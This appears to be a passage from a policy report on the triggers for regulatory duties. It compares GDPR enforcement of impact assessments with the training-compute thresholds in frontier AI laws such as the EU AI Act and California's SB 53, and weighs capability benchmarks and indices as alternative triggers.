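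If authorities enforced ex ante duties only after harm, the distinction between the two kinds of trigger would lose much of its practical value. The evidence from cases with a known origin is mixed. In one of them, hackers stole data on customers' calls from the Greek telecoms company Cosmote in 2020. The investigation found, among other failings, that Cosmote's impact assessment was inadequate, and in early 2022 the Greek authority fined Cosmote €6 million and its parent, OTE, €3.25 million.

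| Case | What brought it to the authority | Did a data leak lead to the case? | What the organisation argued about the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå | Press reports | No | Its own assessment had found no high risk |
| Kymen Vesi | A complaint | No | It had misunderstood the rules |
| Taksi Helsinki | An anonymous tip | No | No known dispute about the definition |
| Glovo | Two complaints | No | The duty did not apply to it |
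| Cosmote and OTE | A security breach | Yes | No known dispute about the definition |
| Aena | A complaint by a non-profit and an individual | No | Its assessments were good enough |

Only the Greek case followed a leak. In the other five, the authority imposed a fine although nobody had stolen or lost any data, so these duties do more than add to the penalty after a disaster. But none of the six began with a routine audit. In each, the authority acted after the processing had started and after an outsider, a journalist or a hacker had exposed something. Most of these investigations began at a stage between ex ante and ex post, when the product was in use but had not yet caused any documented harm.

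That stage can last a long time. Aena ran its programme for about five years before suspending it, and the fine came 17 months later. If the database had leaked in 2021, the duty to assess its risks beforehand would not have protected anyone.

In the broader evidence, security breaches play a larger role. CMS reports that authorities increasingly respond to a cyberattack by examining a company's whole approach to data protection. In its chapter on Spain, CMS adds that the AEPD's fines in 2025, the year of its record fine on Aena, focused mainly on data breaches. The accountancy firm BDO nevertheless reads the Aena decision as a sign that the AEPD is putting more emphasis on duties that apply in advance. BDO may be right, but the AEPD closed 325 cases with a fine that year, so a few prominent decisions about biometric data do not establish a trend.

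These findings are compatible if the two kinds of case start differently. A case that ends in a fine only for a missing assessment or officer tends to begin with a complaint or a tip, while a breach is more likely to have exposed a weak assessment that is one of several failings. The hypothesis that authorities mostly enforce ex ante duties after something has gone wrong therefore holds up well if "gone wrong" includes a complaint, but is too strong if it means only a leak or an injury.

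Enforcement by complaint is more likely to reach processing that people notice. Passengers notice a camera at the boarding gate, and employees usually know that their van has a tracker, but they are much less likely to notice a system that scores them in the background. Complaints also take time and legal knowledge, which organisations have more often than individuals do. In *Data Protection Day*, the Austrian campaign group noyb attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines between 2018 and 2023 to its own litigation. The group has an interest in a high figure, but even half that share would be large for one organisation.

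Enforcement that relies on complaints suits frontier AI only partly. Some of the millions of people who use chatbots will complain, and so will campaign groups. But nobody outside the company is likely to notice a missing risk assessment for a model that the developer uses only internally. An authority would have to rely on employees who speak up, or on regular reports like those that SB 53 requires from large developers.

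### What the published decisions leave out

Any conclusion from published decisions has to allow for the cases that never become visible. Authorities are more likely to investigate after a data breach than when all seems well, and this alone can make breaches look like the usual result of a missing assessment. Suppose that a share $b$ of missing assessments is followed by a breach. The authority discovers the missing assessment with probability $d_1$ if there has been a breach and $d_0$ if there has not. The share of its decisions that follow a breach is then

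$$\frac{b\,d_1}{b\,d_1 + (1-b)\,d_0}$$

If 5% of missing assessments are followed by a breach, and the authority discovers 40% of those but only 1% of the others, then about 68% of its decisions will follow a breach. Someone who read only the decisions would conclude that a missing assessment is usually followed by a breach, although in this example that happens one time in twenty. If the authority inspected controllers at random instead, only 5% of its decisions would follow a breach. The origins of the cases therefore reflect how authorities look for violations more than how dangerous the violations are.

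According to noyb, only 1.3% of cases before EU authorities end in a fine. Others may end with a reprimand, an order, informal advice or no action. A list of fines therefore misses important outcomes, such as Snap's case, in which the ICO got the assessment it wanted and Snap paid nothing.

Many fines also remain unpublished. EU authorities imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, according to the EDPB's annual report as summarised in GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. The Enforcement Tracker grew by only 440 complete entries between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The periods do not match exactly, but the tracker seems to capture roughly a fifth of all fines. Combined with noyb's figure, this would mean about one case in 400 ends in a fine the public can look up.

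The tracker is also more likely to miss some fines than others. CMS explains that in some countries publishing a decision counts as a penalty in itself, so authorities there may keep decisions confidential. Germany imposed the most fines in 2025, with 499, but Spain has led the tracker for seven years running and accounts for about 35% of all entries, so studies based on the tracker largely reflect Spanish enforcement. Spanish law also requires the official gazette to publish fines above €1 million, which makes large cases such as Aena's easier to find than small ones.

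The most important omission from published decisions is the harm that assessments prevented. If an airport considers face recognition, writes an honest impact assessment, finds that QR codes work almost as well, and drops the idea, the duty has worked, but no authority will issue a decision about it. Assessments that changed nothing are missing from the published decisions too. Those decisions almost entirely concern organisations that failed to comply, so they cannot show whether the duty is worth the burden it places on organisations that comply.

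Comparing similar organisations with and without the duty would give better evidence, and the Estonian thresholds could make this possible. Under the authority's guideline, a clinic with 5,500 patients should have a data protection officer, while an otherwise similar clinic with 4,500 normally does not need one. If enough clinics follow the guideline, a researcher could compare how often those on either side of the threshold lose data. However, an officer may also make a clinic better at noticing and reporting breaches, so the safer clinics could appear to have more of them. The EDPB's four factors do not allow such a study because they set no point at which the duty begins.

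## Training compute as the trigger

The GDPR's drafters considered numerical thresholds and left them out. The first frontier AI laws instead set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can check whether its model exceeds this threshold with a short calculation, whereas a clinic with 7,000 patients may need a lawyer to determine whether its records are "large-scale" under the GDPR. But a clear threshold can still select the wrong models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold used by three American states.

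### How to estimate training compute

In the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, processing a token takes two operations per parameter because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Learning from the token takes four more because the training software calculates how the prediction error depends on both the parameters and the signals passed between layers.

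A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, and one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

These are the sizes of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family, which anyone can download. The smaller one is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. Training compute for the larger one was almost four times the EU's threshold, but well under half of the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

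Outsiders who do not know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. If the true share is 30% or 50%, the total is 3.1 or 5.2 × 10^25. An error of this size can change whether a model is judged to exceed a threshold only if its compute is close to that threshold.

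Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek made its R1 model by training V3 further, and Bommasani and colleagues counted R1 among the eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. R1 was below both thresholds unless the further training took twice as many operations as the original run.

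Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. This could matter for a small model that learns mostly from text written by a larger one, because producing that text may take more computation than training on it.

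### The thresholds in current laws and bills

President Biden set the figure of 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached it at the time, and finds no strong technical basis for the numbers in any current law. California adopted the figure in SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A bipartisan draft in the US House, the Great American AI Act, would put the same threshold into federal law.

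| Law or proposal | Status | Training compute above | 70-billion model | 405-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Below | Above |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Below | Below |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Enacted | 10^26 | Below | Below |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | Below | Below |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | 10^26 | Below | Below |
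| Anthropic's proposal for large developers | Proposed since June 2026 | 10^25 | Below | Above |

SB 53 covers a developer from the moment it starts a large enough training run. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" the necessary computing power. This solves much of the timing problem with triggers based on users or test results, because a company knows before a training run begins how much computing power it plans to use.

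California's strictest duties also depend on revenue. The $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, as the National Law Review explains. An Assembly committee originally set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly bill analysis.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but not to whether it can train a powerful model. Suppose a chip like the one in the hardware example costs $2 an hour to rent. It performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations per hour, so 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. A company that has raised $1 billion from investors but has no revenue could pay for several training runs of that size and still face only the lighter duties.

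According to Maldonado, New York's RAISE Act originally had a condition that a model's computation cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. A cost condition would have covered the well-funded company with no sales, but it becomes narrower as chips get cheaper. If the hourly price in the example fell to $1, the same model would cost $70 million to train and would no longer meet the condition.

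Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on statements by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. Companies rarely propose rules that they expect to burden them more than most of their competitors, but Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data and might be wrong about them.

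### Presumption and rebuttal in the EU

In the American laws, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so whether a model counts as one does not depend on how capable it turns out to be. The AI Act instead gives extra duties to developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

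Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, they will often know before the run ends that the model will pass the threshold. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category and the duties apply.

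Maldonado describes a rebuttal as showing that a model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. If so, rebuttals should get easier over time for models of any fixed size. A developer would have struggled in the summer of 2024 to argue that a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations was far behind the best, but would have a strong case if it trained the same model with the same methods today. The EU can therefore keep an old threshold for a while without burdening the developers of many weak models, provided that developers are willing to write rebuttals and the Commission has staff to read them.

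The AI Act's presumption resembles the Working Party's two-criteria rule for impact assessments, but it is harder to rebut. A controller only has to record its reasons for not doing an assessment in its own files, whereas an AI developer has to convince the Commission. The Commission can review these arguments because it has only a few dozen models to consider.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. American state laws have no similar provision. If DeepSeek released a model like R1 today and it proved dangerous, the Commission could designate it, while California would have to change its law to cover it.

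Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish developers' rebuttals or its reasons for accepting them. An outsider would have to infer a successful rebuttal from the list's omission of a model known to be above 10^25 FLOP, but a late notification or an outdated list could easily explain the same omission. The reasons would be worth publishing because other developers could learn from them what evidence is enough.

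### Forecasts of how many models the thresholds will catch

Developers' largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. In their central case, the total computation available for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train the models they release, and 30% from 2027. They divided this training computation among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest.

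Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method for 10^26, with separate scenarios for low and high investment. The largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the low scenario and about $1 trillion in the high one.

| Threshold | Forecast | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
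| 10^26 | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its low scenario to its high one. Both forecasts cover only models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notable models, such as heavy use or a high training cost, so they may be too low. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a training run, whereas a law might count each version. But the forecasts also include some models that the laws don't cover. Kumar and Manning mention models that their developers offer only in China, and image or video generators that may not count as general-purpose.

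So far, fewer models have passed the 10^26 threshold than either group expected. CSIS reported that Epoch AI was tracking three in May 2026, though that count may be incomplete. Epoch AI's central forecast had been about ten by the start of that year. Even the low scenario had about ten by the start of 2027. Counts for the lower threshold are also uncertain. Kumar and Manning found roughly 30 models above 10^25 in Epoch AI's data in April 2025, but CSIS reported only about 18 a year later, probably because the two counts treated uncertain estimates differently.

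Even if the forecasts for 2028 are right, counting models overstates the burden. A company with ten covered models needs only one safety framework, although it may need ten transparency reports. The 165 models in the central forecast might come from twenty or thirty companies.

The technology investor David Sacks objected to the lower threshold in October 2026, after a draft federal bill written by Anthropic became public. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

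Sacks's objection is partly right. At the same illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the cost will keep falling. If a threshold of 10^25 were the only condition, it would cover small companies within a few years. Adding a revenue condition like California's $500 million would exempt nearly all start-ups, however cheap computation became. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to look closely at a bill's second condition than to keep the threshold at 10^26.

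Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It covers a median of 14 to 16 models a year, with little growth. This would suit those who want the law to stay focused on a few leading developers. But it would also release a developer from its duties for a model because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the first model had become no safer.

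### Anthropic's disclosure and what 10^26 misses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace their work by a measure of how well their models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

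*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. Anthropic's models are therefore below 10^26 even by SB 53's broad way of counting. The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". Anthropic has given no figures for individual models, so it is unclear which of them exceed the proposed threshold of 10^25.

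Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement, which covers only "most" models, is consistent with the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Given Anthropic's revenue, one model above the threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it would have to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, and the smaller Claude models would not count. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the law would not stop a less careful company from releasing equally capable models without them.

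According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside the scope of regulation. A compute threshold can therefore also weaken a duty meant to respond to actual harm. If the law requires developers to report incidents only when they involve frontier models, the authorities may not learn of a serious incident involving a smaller one.

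Earlier evidence suggested that leading models did not need 10^26 operations. In March 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a correction to an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told the article's author that the model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was another of the eight frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues named that month. Some later models may have been much bigger, as Anthropic predicted, but most of the 2026 models stayed below the threshold.

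After many people found the very large GPT-4.5 disappointing, OpenAI also stopped making each generation far bigger than the last. Earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as their predecessors, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, its main training run would have taken about 10^27 operations. The forecasts of Epoch AI and of Kumar and Manning extrapolated from years when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones, which may explain why fewer models than predicted have passed 10^26 operations.

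Developers still spend heavily on computation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At $140 million per run, that quarter's spending could have paid for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of it presumably goes to serving customers and running experiments, neither of which counts towards a single model's training compute. The experiments help a company find more efficient training methods, so a large research budget can keep its models below the threshold.

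### How efficiency gains shift the meaning of a threshold

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor of $g$ each year, a result that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. The table starts from a model that needs 10^26 operations and compares a sixfold yearly gain with a slower, threefold one.

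| Time | Operations needed at a sixfold gain | Operations needed at a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer two years from now could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example, and well below the EU's threshold. Even at the threefold rate, the developer would need barely more than 10^25 operations.

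The same formula shows how long a lower threshold would last. At a sixfold annual gain, the operations needed fall to a tenth in about 15 months. If 10^26 is the right threshold for a certain level of danger today, 10^25 will be right for the same level in early 2028, and legislators would then have to lower the threshold again. At a threefold annual gain, they would have about 25 months.

These rates are averages. Progress may be faster in programming than in biology, and some methods help only large models. The gains also reach companies at different times. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, it can build a more capable model than they can while staying under the same threshold. The company with the best methods is then most likely to have dangerous models that the law does not cover.

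Efficiency gains also explain why people who agree that 10^26 is a poor threshold want to move it in opposite directions. Maldonado worries that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. If the law is meant to supervise whoever is at the frontier, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Anthropic, by contrast, wants a lower threshold. If the law is meant to supervise every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because building such a model takes less computation every year.

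SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk supports the second reading. It refers to deaths and property damage, and a model does not become less able to cause them when a competitor overtakes it. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first reading, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. A reasonable argument for that approach is that defences such as better-secured software may improve over time and make an old model less dangerous. But defences do not improve equally everywhere, and they may not always keep up.

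Maldonado proposes defining frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks, which would avoid the question of whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. She would have Congress give the task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency. A definition by capability would require tests, which have problems of their own.

### Computation used to run a model

Training is only one way computation makes a model more capable. Current models can also use more computation on a single task by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the AI Act, Biden's executive order and the British government's approach, and found that none attached any duty to this use of computation.

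Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model only makes predictions and does not learn from its errors. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 1.4 × 10^16, or 200 times as many. The extra reasoning can let the model solve a problem it would usually get wrong, but the legal trigger depends on training compute, which remains 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

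Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers directly might need only 10^24 if the model does enough extra computation while it runs. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the actual reduction will vary a lot between tasks. Checking many attempts is easy in programming, where software can test each one, but much harder where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

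Adding the computation used to run a model to the total would not fix the threshold, because the total would then mostly measure how popular the model is. Running a model has used as much computation as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which ten million users would reach in 300 days at 15,000 tokens each per day. Danger depends on how much computation goes into a single task, which varies with each user's budget and can change from one request to the next.

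High running costs offer some protection. Someone who needs thousands of attempts to get a dangerous result has to pay for them, and a company that runs the model on its own servers may notice. This protection is weaker for models that people can download. Ansari also points to compression, which lets developers fit capable models onto consumer hardware, where no provider can monitor them.

### Compute as a first filter

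Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy, and proposed using it as an initial filter to decide which models regulators examine more closely, for instance by requiring notification and testing. They argued that test results, rather than the amount of compute, should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

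Part of this defence has held up. Developers can still calculate training compute before they train, and no other trigger for frontier models is nearly as easy to determine that early. Existing laws also mostly follow the advice about safeguards. SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to assess risks and respond to what they find, rather than prescribing particular protections based on the number of operations used to train a model.

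Outsiders have had less success verifying training compute. According to McCandlish, they generally overestimated how much Anthropic used. Laboratories usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and he acknowledged that publishing them has a downside for Anthropic. A regulator can still verify a developer's figure if it can demand training records or ask the data centre's owner. Because journalists and rivals cannot do this, a developer that wrongly reports a figure below the threshold is unlikely to be challenged publicly.

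Compute is still a useful guide to capability when models differ in compute by a very wide margin. A model trained with 10^21 operations is very unlikely to compete with Claude. But current laws depend on the correlation holding within a factor of ten, and differences in methods between companies and between years can easily have a larger effect than that. At the sixfold yearly rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2026 produce about the same capability as 1.4 × 10^27 in 2024. Ansari reports that the researcher Sara Hooker had already argued in the debate over thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable.

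A first filter can acceptably catch harmless models, because a later test can release them, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches that test. The Claude disclosure is therefore stronger evidence against a threshold of 10^26 than any of the forecasts about hundreds of covered models. If most of the year's models from a leading developer are below the threshold, it has failed as a first filter, the only use for which Heim and Koessler recommended it, although their general argument for starting with a filter still stands. They also expected regulators to update the number and add other measures.

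A lower threshold would work better if it triggered only light duties. Suppose that notifying an authority costs a developer $20,000 per model. Notifications for all 165 models in Kumar and Manning's central forecast would cost $3.3 million in total, a small fraction of the cost of training even one of them. If full risk assessments cost $5 million each, the total would be $825 million, and it would be reasonable to ask for better evidence of danger than an operation count before requiring them. At present, a large developer's first frontier model triggers nearly all of SB 53's duties at once, so lowering the threshold to cover more models would also extend the expensive duties.

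The filter also needs a way to include models that it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below 10^25, although it or its scientific panel has to notice them first. SB 53 has no such provision. In November 2026 California's government proposed a change that could make the threshold less important. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. If "all" includes every firm that trains a small model, California would have far more companies to supervise and would need another way to decide which to examine first.

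## Capability as the trigger

If lawmakers care about what a model can do, the most direct trigger is a capability test. A developer or regulator can give the model programming tasks, exam questions or a simulated computer network to break into, and the law can attach duties to the results. A model that performs as well as the leading ones is then covered however few operations its training took, which solves the problem that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. But someone has to choose the tests, combine many results into one answer and decide which result triggers the duties.

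### The AI Act's moving definition

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to meet this standard. Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that the Act otherwise requires an evaluation with appropriate technical tools, and that benchmark results are among the criteria the Commission uses when it designates models itself.

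Vanschoren's study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published in October 2025. The studies cover topics including compute, capabilities, safety tests and reach. The Commission can use them to apply the Act but does not have to follow them.

Under a relative definition, the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a model more capable than the current leader. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates from a chart that the model scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, against about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. If a regulator had covered every model within ten points of the leader, its threshold would have risen from about 143 to about 151 in those two months. A model with a score of 149 would have left the category without having changed.

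Developers would also find it hard to plan. When they start training a model, they do not know what competitors will release before it comes out, so they cannot tell whether it will be close to the frontier by then.

### How an index puts models on one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score. Models are often tested on different benchmarks, so their scores can't be compared directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compare them. If enough models have been tested on the same two benchmarks, their results show how much harder one is than the other. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

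The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three or fewer.
2. Assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which reflects how similar its tasks are in difficulty.
3. Let a computer search for the values that best reproduce the real scores.
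4. Fix the scale. Only differences between the numbers matter, so the researchers set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The assumed relationship between capability and score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of about 28% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0, both would score above 99.9%, and their scores would be too close to show the difference in capability.

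A capability of 2.65 means little on its own, so Ho and colleagues also related the scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete:

$$T = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

Here $T$ is the time in minutes that a person would need for the task. The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The newsletter Understanding AI reports the same figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The figures agree partly because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data.

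An index ranks models but does not determine which count as "the most advanced". Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by about 0.55 a year, so a regulator could express the cut-off as a number of years behind the leader. The table applies some possible cut-offs to the 17 models whose scores they list.

| Which models are covered | Lowest score covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader, GPT-5 | 2.65 | 1 |
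| Those within 0.2 of the leader | 2.45 | 4 |
| Those up to one year behind | 2.10 | 9 |
| Those up to two years behind | 1.55 | 16 |

OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, so it would fall outside the one-year line by 0.01, a smaller difference than any index can reliably measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the public version of the index, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could tell whether the model exceeded it. The law would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. The AI Act's compute presumption can serve as one, because it settles whether the developer or the Commission bears the burden of proof.

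Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A fixed threshold still works, because it only needs the index to rank models correctly. The AI Act's relative definition depends more heavily on the index, because it sets the cut-off at some distance behind the leading model and so also needs equal distances to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

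A model's ranking also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Claude models do better on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than Ho and colleagues' formula predicts, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding programming tests to the index would therefore raise Claude's position, and adding image tests would raise Gemini's. If legal duties depended on the ranking, each developer would have a reason to argue for tests on which its own models do badly.

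### General ability and specific dangers

A general index may also miss dangerous capabilities. Vanschoren points out that a model behind the frontier on general tests could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The study therefore proposes using a capability threshold and a set of safety benchmarks together as triggers. The benchmarks would address the risks in the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

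To save money, Vanschoren would reserve the more rigorous safety tests for models that exceed the capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This makes sense for most models, but a dangerous model that is below the threshold and intended for ordinary uses would skip the tests most likely to reveal the danger. Cheap screening tests for every model would reduce this gap.

Safety benchmarks are also less mature than general ones. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests and notes that many cover only narrow topics and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AI Luminate, a broader set from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private so that developers cannot prepare for them. AI Luminate tests whether a model resists dangerous requests rather than what the model can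 do, and a person who downloads a model may be able to remove its tendency to refuse.

### The thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several developers already have capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these thresholds specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Its example is a model that could help people with "basic technical backgrounds" build and use CBRN weapons. This threshold is absolute, so a model that crosses it stays above it even after competitors build better ones.

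The wording leaves a lot to judgment, including how much help counts. The Forum describes one kind of test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31 points. A reader could conclude either that the model more than doubles a novice's chances or that the test has not shown any effect.

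The developer chooses the threshold, commissions the test and decides what the result means for the model's release. Under SB 53, large developers set the thresholds in their own frameworks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. This would make it harder to hide an awkward result, but would not by itself give the evaluators the final decision.

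### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

The measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, how well a model predicts text, needs no exam questions. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. If the model gave the $i$-th token of a test text the probability $p_i$, its loss over $n$ tokens is

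$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

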